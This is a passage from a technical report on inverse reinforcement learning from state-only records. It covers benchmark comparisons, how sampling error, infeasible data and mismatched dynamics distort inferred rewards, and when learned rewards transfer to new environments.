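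### Benchmark results

Ma and colleagues tested SMODICE with one expert trajectory and a dataset of about a million random transitions plus up to 200 expert trajectories with actions. SMODICE came close to the expert's performance on four simulated locomotion tasks and did about as well as DEMODICE, a related method that sees the expert's actions.

Qu and colleagues repeated this kind of test with fewer expert trajectories in the dataset. They used the D4RL benchmark, where random actions score 0 and the reference expert scores 100. The demonstration was again a single trajectory without actions. They combined TGE with two algorithms, IQL and ReBRAC. The table shows their mean scores averaged over Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, with five seeds per task. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent.

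| Larger dataset | SMODICE | PW-DICE | DILO | TGE + IQL | TGE + ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random + 200 expert trajectories | 103 | 107 | 107 | 106 | 109 |
| Random + 30 | 28 | 82 | 90 | 49 | 99 |
| Medium + 200 | 72 | 83 | 98 | 95 | 112 |
| Medium + 30 | 64 | 71 | 67 | 69 | 107 |
| Medium only | 65 | 70 | 63 | 69 | 80 |

DILO, which matches transitions, clearly outperforms SMODICE, which matches states, in the second and third rows. It also does better on three tasks with a simulated hand. With expert trajectories mixed into human demonstrations, DILO averages 96 and SMODICE averages 16. With data from a policy cloned from humans, DILO averages 72 and SMODICE averages 8.

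This is weak evidence that matching transitions improves the results. DILO also drops the discriminator and the upper bound, and uses a different training procedure. PW-DICE matches only states, yet it beats DILO in the last two rows. The states in the locomotion tasks include velocities, so a single state already contains much information about the next one. A fair test would change only whether the method matches states or transitions.

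The comparison between TGE and the other methods has a similar problem. With random data and 30 expert trajectories, the same pseudo-reward scores 49 with IQL and 99 with ReBRAC, so ReBRAC may account for much of TGE's advantage. Qu and colleagues also modified ReBRAC to imitate expert-like transitions more strongly, but made no comparable change to the other methods.

In the first four rows, the larger dataset includes the expert's trajectories, with actions, but doesn't label them as the expert's. Much of the task is therefore to find those trajectories and copy them. This helps explain why SMODICE can succeed despite its loose bound. Far from the starting position, nearly all the data that resemble the expert's states probably come from the expert, so staying close to the dataset's actions there does little harm. The dataset in the last row lacks these trajectories, so it better tests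 whether a method can infer actions from other behaviour. On that dataset, cloning the data scores 60, and every method except TGE with ReBRAC scores between 63 and 70.

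## Noisy, incomplete and mismatched records

Most of the calculations so far used exact occupancies and assumed that the observer knew the correct dynamics, start distribution and discount factor. A real record comes from a limited number of trajectories, and any of those assumptions may be wrong. Some errors are visible in the data, for example as state occupancies that no policy could produce, but others change the inferred reward and still allow a perfect fit.

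### Sampling error

The soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 and d(1) = 0.56 has a reward difference r(1) − r(0) of 2.82. If the recorded d(1) is 0.54, the same calculation gives 1.82, and if it is 0.58, it gives 3.97. An error of two percentage points in the record therefore changes the calculated difference by more than a third.

The estimate is this sensitive because the buttons have only a small effect on the next state, and the observer divides by that effect twice. Replacing every "go 0" with "go 1" raises d(1) by only 0.3, so the observer divides an error in d(1) by 0.3 to get the error in the share of "go 1" presses. The observer then divides the log odds of pressing "go 1" by 0.3 to get the reward difference. Near a share of 0.7, the log odds rise 4.8 times as fast as the share. Together, these steps multiply a small error in d(1) by 4.8/0.3², or about 53. If the buttons worked only 55%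 of the time, 0.05 would replace 0.3, and the multiplier would be 36 times as large for the same share of presses.

Suppose the observer has 600 independent snapshots, drawn with the right discounting. The standard error is then about 0.02 for d(1) and about 1.07 for the reward difference. If each snapshot also showed the next state, the frequency of moves to state 1 would give a standard error of 0.52 for the reward difference. If it showed the button, the standard error would be 0.30. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 from states alone takes about 69,000 snapshots.

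An observer can estimate this error by resampling whole trajectories with replacement, refitting the reward each time and measuring the spread of the fitted rewards. Resampling individual states would understate the error, because states from the same trajectory are not independent.

### Records that no policy could produce

A record with d(1) = 0.67 fits no policy, because no policy spends more than 65% of its discounted time in state 1. In a larger task the limits are harder to see, but a linear program can find them. It minimises

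Σₛ |d(s) − Σₐ μ(s,a)|

over the occupancy polytope. The minimum is zero if some policy fits. Here it is 0.04, because both states are off by 0.02.

The dual of this program shows why it fails by giving a reward between −1 and 1 under which the recorded expert earns more than any policy can. With r = (−1, 1), the recorded expert earns 0.34 and the best policy earns 0.30. If the record is ordered, each state can also be tested separately. The recorded next-state frequencies from that state must be a mixture of its actions' next-state distributions.

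The observer should run this check before fitting, because some methods don't reveal the problem. The earlier linear program for state-only rewards accepts d(1) = 0.67 and returns r = (0, 1) as usual. Its conditions allow V to be larger than the optimal value function, so V = (0.84, 1.84) makes both sides of the equation equal 0.67. Maximum likelihood does reveal the problem, because the reward never stops growing. Each step of the earlier update adds 40(dE(1) − d(1)) to the reward difference, and this increase is always at least 0.8.

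With 600 snapshots, 0.67 is about one standard error above the limit, so sampling error is a good explanation for the excess. With 10,000, it is four standard errors above, and the observer should suspect the assumptions instead.

If the excess is only noise, the observer can project d onto the nearest occupancy that a policy can produce, here d(1) = 0.65. This works for an exactly optimal expert, but a soft-optimal expert would need an infinite reward difference to produce that point, because it is on the boundary. A range is more informative in that case. The achievable occupancies within two standard errors of the record run from 0.63 to 0.65, so the reward difference is at least 8.8.

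Allowing for some suboptimality helps when a record lies just inside the boundary. Suppose an exactly optimal expert always presses "go 1", but sampling error gives d(1) = 0.64. Only constant state-only rewards fit this record exactly. If the observer instead accepts any state-only reward with values between 0 and 1 under which the expert falls short of the best policy by at most 0.02, r(1) − r(0) can range from −0.07 to 1, which nearly determines which state the expert prefers.

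The tolerance does not solve the problem of an impossible record. At d(1) = 0.67, the shortfall under r = (0, 1) is −0.02, which passes any tolerance. Kim and colleagues, whose method uses such tolerances, omit a feasibility condition because they assume every demonstrator's occupancy lies in the polytope.

### Start distribution, discount factor and frame rate

Suppose the same soft-optimal expert starts in state 1 with probability 0.6. It still presses "go 1" with probability 0.7, but d(1) is now 0.61. An observer who assumes a starting probability of 0.5 infers a reward difference of 6.24 instead of 2.82. This mismatch can arise when recordings start partway through the task. If the recordings are ordered, the observer can easily find and fix the error by taking the start distribution from the first recorded states. The expert's policy doesn't change over time, so a trimmed recording is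 still a valid record with a different start. With unordered snapshots, the observer can detect the error only if it pushes d outside the possible range.

One way to mishandle the discount factor is to count snapshots from long recordings without discounting them. The expert above spends 62% of its undiscounted time in state 1, and an observer who treats this as d(1) infers a reward difference of 7.32. For an expert that always presses "go 1", the undiscounted figure is 80%, which the feasibility check would catch.

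The other is to misjudge how much the expert discounts the future, which no check on the record can detect. With a state-only reward, the soft-optimal policy depends on V only through the product γV. If V produces the policy with discount factor γ, then γV/γ′ produces the same policy with any other factor γ′, and the earlier formula for r(s) gives a matching state-only reward. In the example, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5 gives a reward difference of 1.57.

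In larger tasks, the wrong discount factor can also distort the relative sizes of the inferred rewards. Suppose an exactly optimal expert prefers a reward of 1 that is one step away to a reward of R that is three steps away. With γ = 0.5, this preference implies that R is at most 4. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that R is at most 1.23.

A camera that captures only every second step can reverse the conclusion. The agent that tries to stay put has an 80% chance of being in its starting state after one step and a 68% chance after two. The agent that tries to switch also has a 68% chance of being in its starting state after two steps. From either recording, the observer infers an agent that presses the button for its current state 80% of the time.

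Recording too slowly leaves no sign in the two-state example, but in a maze the agent would appear to move two cells in one step. Recording too fast is easier to detect. If every state appears twice, the agent that tries to stay put seems to succeed on 93% of its discounted steps, although the buttons allow at most 80%.

### Variables that the expert saw but the record omits

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Under standard IRL, B appears better and a quarter of the decisions appear to be mistakes.

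Benac and colleagues instead assume that the experts are near-optimal and ask how much hidden information would explain the experts' choices. They fit a single reward to all the data, then freeze it and add a separate adjustment for each trajectory, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small. They use the average size of the adjustments to measure the hidden information.

In a simulated navigation task, a hidden variable determines whether the agent turns left or right. Near the turn, the shared reward predicts 68% of the actions, and the adjusted reward predicts 99.6%. The average adjustment is 1.2 for this task and 2.7 for a task with two independent hidden variables. On hospital data about treating low blood pressure, the average adjustment is 13.7 when the model's only input is the time, and 5.6 when its input includes all the recorded variables.

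The accuracy figures overstate how well the method predicts, because each trajectory's adjustment is fitted to the same actions it is then used to predict. The method also treats any randomness in the experts' choices as missing information. It requires recorded actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a record that contains only states.

The order of the states can still reveal some hidden variables. Suppose the agent receives a signal, not visible to the camera, to stay put in half of the trajectories and to switch in the other half. Over all trajectories, the agent stays on half of its steps, so it seems to press buttons at random. But after staying on one step, it stays on the next 68% of the time, whereas a policy that depends only on the recorded state would give 50%. If the signal changed at random on every step, this pattern would disappear, and the record would look exactly like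 that of an agent pressing buttons at random.

### Transitions that the learner cannot make

The observer may also assume the wrong dynamics for the expert. If the expert's buttons work 90% of the time, d(1) = 0.56 corresponds to a reward difference of 1.55, but an observer who assumes 80% still infers 2.82. The fit is perfect in both cases, so the observer can detect the error only if the expert makes some transition more often than the assumed dynamics allow.

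An observer who knows the expert's dynamics can fit the reward under those dynamics, however different the learner's body is. The problem is harder when the learner has the expert's recorded states but can experiment only in its own body. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022), in *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, illustrate this with a grid. The expert moves diagonally from corner to corner, while the learner can move only horizontally or vertically. The learner can visit every cell that the expert visited, but it can't reproduce any of the expert's transitions. A discriminator on transitions, such as GAIfO's, can then distinguish the two perfectly. It gives all the learner's transitions the same score, so the learner can't use the scores to tell which direction is better.

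Matching states avoids this, and Burnwal and colleagues report that methods for experts whose dynamics differ from the learner's generally match states. But the learner in the grid has to spend some time in cells next to the diagonal, so even its states can't match the expert's exactly.

Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, proposed replacing the expert's demonstration with surrogate demonstrations from the learner itself. Their method, I2L, keeps a buffer of the learner's five best trajectories and repeats three steps:

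1. The learner acts in its own environment and records its states and actions.
2. A critic, trained to separate the expert's states from those in the buffer, scores each new trajectory. A trajectory that scores higher than the worst one in the buffer replaces it.
3. AIRL treats the buffer as the expert and updates the learner's policy. It can do this because the buffer contains actions.

They justify this with a lower bound. If f is the function that AIRL learns and it changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

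Σ μE(s,a)f(s,a) ≥ Σ μB(s,a)f(s,a) − L·W(μE, μB),

where μB is the buffer's occupancy and W is the Wasserstein distance. The bound requires the distance between state-action occupancies, but the critic can measure only the distance between states. Two trajectories with the same states in a different order therefore get the same score. The learned function f also describes the surrogate's behaviour in the learner's body, so it is not an estimate of the expert's own reward.

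Gangwani and Peng tested I2L with one demonstration of 1,000 states, averaging over eight runs. The table shows the learner's returns under the same gravity as the expert and under half that gravity.

| Method | Learner's gravity | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIfO | Same | 5,082 | 3,122 | 2,121 | 3,452 |
| GAIfO | Half | 1,518 | 2,995 | 1,683 | 594 |
| I2L | Same | 5,240 | 4,107 | 2,751 | 3,320 |
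| I2L | Half | 4,155 | 3,547 | 2,566 | 1,617 |

Matching states was not enough by itself. When the learner's body was twice as dense, the return of GAIfO, a version of GAIL that matches states, fell from 5,974 to 923 on HalfCheetah, while I2L's fell from 5,240 to 3,975. I2L's return on Ant still fell by half. GAIL and AIRL, which used the expert's actions, generally did worse than I2L, since an action that works in one body may do something else in another.

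### Later methods for mismatched dynamics

The 2022 method, AILO, trains an advisor to choose, at each state the expert visited, the action that would bring the learner's body closest to the expert's next state. A network scores each transition by how close it is to the recorded ones, so a transition that nearly matches still receives some reward. The learner then imitates the advisor's choices at the expert's states.

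This target is easier to approach than the expert's transitions, but the learner may still be unable to match it. In the grid, the advisor acts only on diagonal cells, and the learner has to leave the diagonal to get from one to the next. Gangwani and colleagues rely on adversarial training to bring the learner back. Across three simulated bodies with changed mass, gravity or joint friction, the learner achieved 50% to 84% of the expert's return, while the advisor alone achieved 7% to 66%. AILO made little progress on Ant with half the gravity or on a humanoid with twice the mass. The main comparison is with GAIfO and another adversarial method, so it doesn't show whether AILO improves on I2L.

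Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*, consider a learner that trains in an inaccurate simulator but must act in the expert's real environment. During training, an opponent takes control with probability 1 − α and chooses the worst action. This prepares the learner for any environment where each action has its simulated effects with probability α and the simulated effects of other actions otherwise. They report that, with a suitable α, the learner transfers better than one trained with GAIfO, but choosing α requires some access to the real environment.

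In the two-button example with α = 0.9, the method covers buttons that work between 74% and 80% of the time. No value of α covers buttons that work 90% of the time, because no mixture of the simulated buttons is that reliable. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) describes a method that trains in several environments instead. In its tests with state-only demonstrations, every method failed on Ant when gravity or mass varied.

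Another approach is to give less weight to the parts of a demonstration that the learner can't reproduce. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) train a network to reconstruct the robot's own transitions. The discriminator then gives less weight to any expert transition that the network reconstructs poorly, because the robot has probably never done anything like it.

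One test of EF-GAIfO mixes slow and fast demonstrations along the same path, where the fast ones exceed the learner's speed limit. A recording with missing frames would look much like a fast demonstration. EF-GAIfO reached the goal in 90% of trials, compared with 15% for GAIfO. By the end of training, it gave the slow demonstrations an average weight of 0.92 and the fast ones 0.14. On a real four-legged robot that had to pick up an object, it succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials, compared with 10% to 20% for GAIfO, with ten trials per setting.

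The weights measure only what the robot has done, so a feasible move that it never tries keeps a low weight. The cutoffs also depend on percentiles of the demonstrations' own errors, so the training schedule partly determines how many transitions count as feasible. If every transition is impossible, as in the grid, down-weighting leaves nothing useful to imitate.

It may be better to avoid recording movements that the robot can't make. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) uses an inverse dynamics model to guess the robot's action for each recorded movement and a forward model to predict the result of that action. A large gap between the prediction and the recording suggests that the robot can't make the movement. The handheld recording device vibrates when a movement exceeds the robot's limits, and a colour-coded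 display shows afterwards which parts of the movement were a problem. In tests with 15 participants and two tasks, imitation performance with this feedback was more than 3.2 times as high as without it.

### Suboptimal experts

An expert may also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the recording. The soft-optimal model allows for mistakes but assumes that costly ones are rarer, by an exact formula. Kim and colleagues, whose method intersects the reward sets of several demonstrators, assume only an upper limit ε on each one's shortfall. They keep the dual program's constraints on V and add one condition for each demonstrator k:

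(1−γ) Σ ν₀(s)V(s) − Σ r(s,a)μₖ(s,a) ≤ εₖ.

For state-only rewards, Σ r(s)dₖ(s) replaces the sum over actions, so the same linear program works without recorded actions. Suppose the true reward is (0, 1) and a clumsy demonstrator has d(1) = 0.60, a shortfall of 0.05. If the observer sets ε to 0.05 and scales rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, as in the paper, r(1) − r(0) can be anything from −0.2 to 1. If a better demonstrator has d(1) = 0.62 and the observer sets ε to 0.03, the lower end rises to −0.11.

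The paper also limits how misleading the remaining rewards can be. Under any of them, the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy for that reward by at most ε plus the total absolute difference between the demonstrator's occupancy and the truly optimal policy's. For the clumsy demonstrator, this limit is 0.15, and the actual worst case is 0.06. Kim and colleagues construct datasets where this limit is arbitrarily small, but maximum-entropy and ranking methods still return a reward with a substantial error.

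The guarantee holds only if ε is large enough. If the observer sets ε to 0.02 for the clumsy demonstrator, r(1) − r(0) must lie between −0.08 and 0.4, which excludes the true value of 1. The observer gets no warning, because a constant reward satisfies every limit and the program therefore always has a solution. One safeguard is to require a minimum level of competence. If the demonstrator must also earn at least 0.05 more than random button-pressing, r(1) − r(0) must be at least 0.5. The program then has no solution with ε = 0.02, but with the correct ε of 0.05 it allows every value from 0.5 to 1.

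## Using the learned reward under different dynamics

One reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour is that the reward may still be useful where the old behaviour no longer works. A learned reward transfers to new dynamics if its optimal policy there is also optimal, or nearly optimal, for the expert's true reward. A perfect fit to the original record doesn't guarantee transfer.

In the two-state example, a reward for pressing "go 1" explains an expert with d(1) = 0.65 as well as r = (0, 1) does. But if the expert wanted to be in state 1, the button reward fails when the buttons are switched, as the first section showed, because the agent keeps pressing "go 1". An agent with r = (0, 1) switches to "go 0" and still spends 65% of its discounted time in state 1.

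State-only rewards can also fail when the dynamics change. Suppose the expert gets 1 for being in state 1 but loses 0.2 each time it presses "go 1". Compared with "go 0", this button raises the chance of state 1 at the next step by 0.6, which adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the expert's expected discounted reward. That exceeds the 0.2 penalty, so the expert always presses "go 1", and the linear program for state-only rewards returns r = (0, 1). If the buttons wear out and work only 60% of the time, "go 1" raises the chance of state 1 by only 0.2, which adds 0.1. The expert would now press "go 0", but an agent maximizing the fitted reward would still press "go 1".

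The table shows how much of this expert's true reward each agent would earn, as a normalised total.

| Buttons | Agent with the true reward | Agent with r = (0, 1) | Agent rewarded for "go 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Work 60% of the time | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Switched | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

All three rewards explain the original behaviour equally well. Recording the button presses wouldn't have helped to tell them apart, because the expert presses "go 1" every time under each of them.

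### Which rewards work under all dynamics

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics being considered. Theorem 5.1 of their AIRL paper gives conditions under which a state-only reward has this property. Theorem 5.2, a converse, states that a reward r′(s,a,s′) that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend on the state alone.

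The paper's appendix adds to Theorem 5.2 the assumption that the true reward is state-only. The theorem fails without it because the true reward transfers perfectly to any dynamics, even if it depends on actions. For the expert that is penalized for pressing "go 1", the reward that transfers to all dynamics includes that penalty. Theorem 5.2 therefore doesn't justify fitting a state-only reward to an expert whose reward may depend on its actions.

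The proof uses an example with three states. From S, action a leads to A, where the agent gets a reward of 1, and action b leads to B, where it gets a reward of -1. The agent then returns to S. Moving these rewards from the states to the actions that lead there doesn't change the optimal policy. But if a and b switch effects, an agent with the action rewards still chooses a, which now leads to B.

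This rules out one action-dependent reward. To rule out every action-dependent reward r′(s,a), we can imagine disconnecting the buttons, so that every action in a state has the same effect. An agent with a state-only reward would then be indifferent between the actions, whereas an agent with the reward r′(s,a) would be indifferent only if r′ were the same for all of them.

However, the theorem is false as stated for rewards that depend on the next state. Potential shaping turns r(s) into r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which depends on s′ but has the same optimal policy as r(s) under all dynamics, so a reward can transfer perfectly without being state-only. The theorem's conclusion does hold for rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

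### The maze and the disabled robot

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and training a new agent on it in another. They drew new transition probabilities for the randomly generated tasks described earlier. The new agent did as well with AIRL's state-only reward as with the true one. When they let AIRL learn a reward that also depended on the action, the new agent did only slightly better than a random policy.

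In a second test, a point moves through a small maze towards a goal. A wall forces it to go round on the left in the demonstrations and on the right in the new maze. Only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the goal. Rewards that depended on the action favoured the old path, which was now blocked.

The third test used the four-legged robot with two disabled legs that Ni and colleagues later borrowed for f-IRL. A new agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn and face the direction of travel, then crawl with its hind legs, whereas the original robot ran sideways. It scored 130.3, against 315.5 with the true reward, as listed earlier. The policy learned by GAIL scored −58.8. (The −29.9 that Ni and colleagues list for GAIL on this task is its score in the maze.)

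A state-only reward wasn't enough by itself. GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that compares whole trajectories, scored −43.4 on the disabled robot with a state-only reward and −44.8 with an action-dependent one. Fu and colleagues report that GAN-GCL also learned poorly in the original environment, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of restricting the reward to states.

Restricting the reward to states can also make the original behaviour harder to reproduce. On HalfCheetah with unchanged dynamics, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an action-dependent reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. This may be because the true reward depends partly on actions, which Yang and colleagues say is common in locomotion tasks.

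Fu and colleagues also note that a learned reward can give poor guidance to a new agent that starts from scratch. By the end of training, the learner visits only a narrow range of states, and the reward can lose the signals that guided earlier policies. To reduce this problem, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

All of these tests used the expert's actions, which AIRL's discriminator requires. They are evidence that state-only rewards can transfer, but not that an observer could learn equally good rewards from states alone. The f-IRL test on the same robot comes closer to showing this, since f-IRL fits its reward to states.

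### Exact transfer requires the reward up to a constant

For a soft-optimal expert with recorded actions, the rewards that fit differ by shaping terms. Written as a reward on states and actions, a shaping term is

Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)|s,a].

The expectation depends on the dynamics, so if they change slightly, this term is usually no longer a shaping term, and adding it to the reward changes the agent's behaviour.

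Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study all dynamics within some small distance of the original. They prove that the rewards that fit the expert all lead to the same optimal policies under these dynamics if and only if they differ from the true reward only by a constant. The proof finds two sets of dynamics near the original such that only constant shifts of the reward leave the optimal policies unchanged under both. The same requirement applies to any "full-dimensional" set of dynamics, meaning one that contains some dynamics together with every sufficiently small change to them.

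A single environment never satisfies this requirement if there is more than one state and the reward can be any function of the state and the action. It can satisfy the requirement if the reward is restricted to a smaller class. Unordered states determine the reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the expert is soft-optimal with a known λ and visits every state, and the rank condition from earlier holds. The learned reward then transfers to any dynamics.

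Some changes to the environment are harmless even without such a restriction. A new starting distribution, for example, doesn't change which terms count as shaping, so every reward that fits a soft-optimal expert in all states still produces the expert's policy.

### Rewards on transitions

An observer who has the states in order might instead fit a reward r(s,s′). Shaping then doesn't change which policies are optimal under new dynamics, because γΦ(s′) uses the state the agent actually reaches. The button reward in the first section also came from shaping, but it replaced Φ(s′) with its average under the original dynamics, which was no longer correct after the buttons were switched.

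Rewards on transitions have another ambiguity, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call S′-redistribution in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The rewards for individual next states can change while the expected reward of every action stays the same. Rewards that are equivalent in this way may no longer be equivalent when the dynamics change.

In the earlier three-state example, "centre" leads to the middle and "ends" leads to the left or the right with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward for arriving on the right and subtracting 1 for arriving on the left changes the average reward of neither button, so behaviour stays the same. If "ends" is then altered so that it always leads to the right, pressing it earns an extra 1 every time. This can't happen in the two-state example with a reward r(s,s′), because the two buttons have linearly independent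 effects and there are only two next states.

In a deterministic maze, redistribution changes only the rewards for transitions that no action can cause. The record contains no information about these rewards, but they matter once removing a wall makes some of those transitions possible.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a model of behaviour is unaffected by redistribution, then for any different dynamics, the rewards that fit cannot guarantee the right optimal policy. The result covers both exactly optimal and soft-optimal experts. A stronger version uses a distance between rewards, based on how differently they rank policies, with a maximum of 1. For any expert of these kinds, some pairs of rewards that fit are at distance 1 under the new dynamics, even if the dynamics changed in only one state.

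They prove matching results for a change in the discount factor, provided that the agent's actions have some effect on the next state. Here shaping causes the problem. Suppose the observer fits a reward with discount factor γ, and a new agent uses γ′. The shaping term can be written as

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets doesn't change which policy is optimal for the new agent, but the last term acts as a real reward for arriving in s′. For example, if r = (0, 1) is shaped with Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 3, then with γ = 0.5, arriving in state 1 is worth 0.5 more than arriving in state 0, the same as before shaping. With γ′ = 0.9, the difference is 0.5 × 3 + 0.9 × (1 − 3) = −0.3, so the new agent avoids state 1.

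### Learning from two environments

A second environment can separate rewards that look the same in the first. Let w be the reward for being in state 1 and c the reward for pressing "go 1", which is negative if the button has a cost. For a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1, the log odds of pressing "go 1" are

c + 0.3w

with the original buttons. The observer learns this sum but not its parts. If the buttons work 60% of the time, the log odds are c + 0.1w.

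A soft-optimal version of the expert that loses 0.2 reward for pressing "go 1" has log odds of 0.1 in the first environment and −0.1 in the second. Subtracting gives 0.2w = 0.2, so w = 1 and c = −0.2. This reward transfers to any other pair of buttons.

In general, an observer who records actions in two environments knows that any error in the reward must be a shaping term in both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit Rolland and colleagues with the exact test, published in 2022. For each environment, make a matrix with one row for each state and action and one column for each state, so that multiplying it by Φ gives the shaping terms. Put the two matrices side by side. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the rank of the combined matrix is

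2|S| − 1.

The rank can't be higher, because a constant reward is a shaping term in every environment.

### When nearly optimal is not enough

The rank test assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. With limited data, the observer can find only a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that such a reward can transfer badly even when the environments pass the test.

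Their example has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The expert gets a reward of 1 in state 1. In the first environment, each step leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, the probability of moving to state 0 is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. These environments pass the rank test for any β above zero.

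Reversing the sign of the reward, so that the agent loses 1 in state 1, changes nothing in the first environment, because the agent has no control there. In the second, with β = 0.01, the expert takes action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.498, and an agent with the reversed reward does so with probability 0.502. An observer would need at least about 10,000 recorded choices in that state to tell the two agents apart.

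In a third environment, state 1 is permanent and the agent chooses whether to leave state 0. An agent with the true reward soon leaves and spends 94% of its discounted time in state 1. An agent with the reversed reward stays in state 0 on 96% of its steps there. It still spends 64% of its discounted time in state 1, mainly because it starts there half the time. The loss in total discounted reward, including the entropy bonus, is about 4.81. (The paper's formula for this environment has s = 1 where s = 0 is needed to reproduce that number.)

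Restricting the reward to states would not have prevented this, because the reversed reward already depends only on the state. The second environment also satisfies the rank condition for state-only rewards, but it fails in practice for the same reason that buttons with almost identical effects made the earlier estimates inaccurate.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define ε-transferability to allow for small errors. A reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of them, its optimal policy achieves a true reward within ε of the maximum. They then replace the rank test with a measure of how different two environments are.

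### Principal angles

The shaping terms of each environment form a subspace, like a line or plane through the origin. Principal angles measure the tilt between two such subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The first principal angle between two environments is always zero, because constant rewards belong to both subspaces. The second is greater than zero exactly when the environments pass the rank test.

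In the two-button example, the observer learns from each environment that (w, c) lies on a certain line. The original buttons give the line c + 0.3w = constant. The 60% buttons give c + 0.1w = constant, which meets the first line at 11 degrees. The switched buttons give c − 0.3w = constant, which meets the first line at 33 degrees. These angles are also the second principal angles.

When the data are noisy, each line becomes a strip. Two strips that cross at a small angle overlap in a long, thin diamond, so the learned reward could be far from the true one even if both strips are narrow. If each strip extends a distance x on either side of its line and the lines meet at an angle θ, the far corner of the diamond is x/sin(θ/2) from the centre.

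The main theorem follows this picture. Suppose each of two soft-optimal experts falls short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the learned reward. The reward is then ε-transferable to all dynamics, with

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where θ₂ is the second principal angle. The constants η and σ relate distances between rewards to losses in performance. For the same ε̂ and the same constants, the bound is nine times lower with the switched buttons than with the 60% buttons.

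The constants can make the guarantee very weak. With the entropy bonus used throughout this report, the bound contains a factor of exp[2R/(λ(1−γ))], where R is the largest reward in absolute value. With R = 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their result covers the worst case and leave open when the constants can be improved.

An experiment tested the idea in a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra step. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more and increased the second principal angle. The learned reward then came closer to the true one and transferred better, both to a south wind and to a grid without wind where the actions had been rearranged. The demonstrations, between 1,000 and a million per setting, included actions.

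### Small changes in dynamics

A second theorem covers a reward learned from one expert and used under new dynamics P. It is ε-transferable with

ε = (2/η) max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max},

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the observer would consider. The angle shrinks to zero as P approaches the original dynamics, so a sufficiently small change causes only a small additional loss.

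This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who found that the slightest change could lead to the greatest possible error. The difference is that they put no limit on the size of the reward. Take the true reward (0, 1) and add a shaping term with Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 40. Under the original dynamics, the rewards on states and actions become

| | "go 1" | "go 0" |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 | −16 | −4 |
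| State 1 | 25 | 37 |

State 1 is now worth 41 more than state 0. Pressing "go 1" gives 12 less immediate reward than pressing "go 0" but 0.3 × 41 = 12.3 more future reward, so the agent still prefers it by 0.3. If the buttons work 79% of the time instead of 80%, the gain in future reward falls to 0.29 × 41 = 11.89, and the agent switches to "go 0".

An observer who only considers rewards between −1 and 1 would reject this table. Limiting the size of the reward, or penalising large values during fitting, therefore helps with small changes in dynamics, but not much with large ones, since the button reward that failed at the start of this section was no larger than the true reward.

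### State-only records from several environments

When the record contains only state occupancies, each environment provides less information. The reward has |S||A| unknown values, or |S||A| − 1 if we ignore a constant shift. A state occupancy contains at most |S| − 1 independent numbers, because its entries sum to one. For soft-optimal experts with a known λ and an unrestricted reward, the number of environments must therefore be at least

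(|S||A| − 1)/(|S| − 1).

When there is a choice of actions, the observer always needs more environments than there are actions. The two-button example needs at least three environments. A task with 100 states and four actions needs at least five, whereas two could be enough if the record included actions. Ordered states can supply as much information as actions if the actions' effects are linearly independent in every environment.

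The count is a minimum, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that the rewards can be recovered. If two buttons have the same effects in every environment, their rewards r₁ and r₂ can't be told apart from recorded states. With λ = 1, r₁ and r₂ affect how often the expert uses the pair only through log(exp r₁ + exp r₂). The count also doesn't apply to exactly optimal experts, because their behaviour gives inequalities instead of equations.

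Knowing the structure of the reward can reduce the number of environments needed. If the observer knows that the reward consists of w for state 1 and c for pressing "go 1", two state occupancies are enough. The soft-optimal expert with w = 1 and c = −0.2 has d(1) = 0.507 with the original buttons and 0.498 when they work 60% of the time. These two numbers determine w and c, but very imprecisely. An error of one percentage point in the second number would change the estimate of w by about 2. The same error would change it by about 0.24 if the second number came from an environment with switched buttons.

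### Choosing which environments to use

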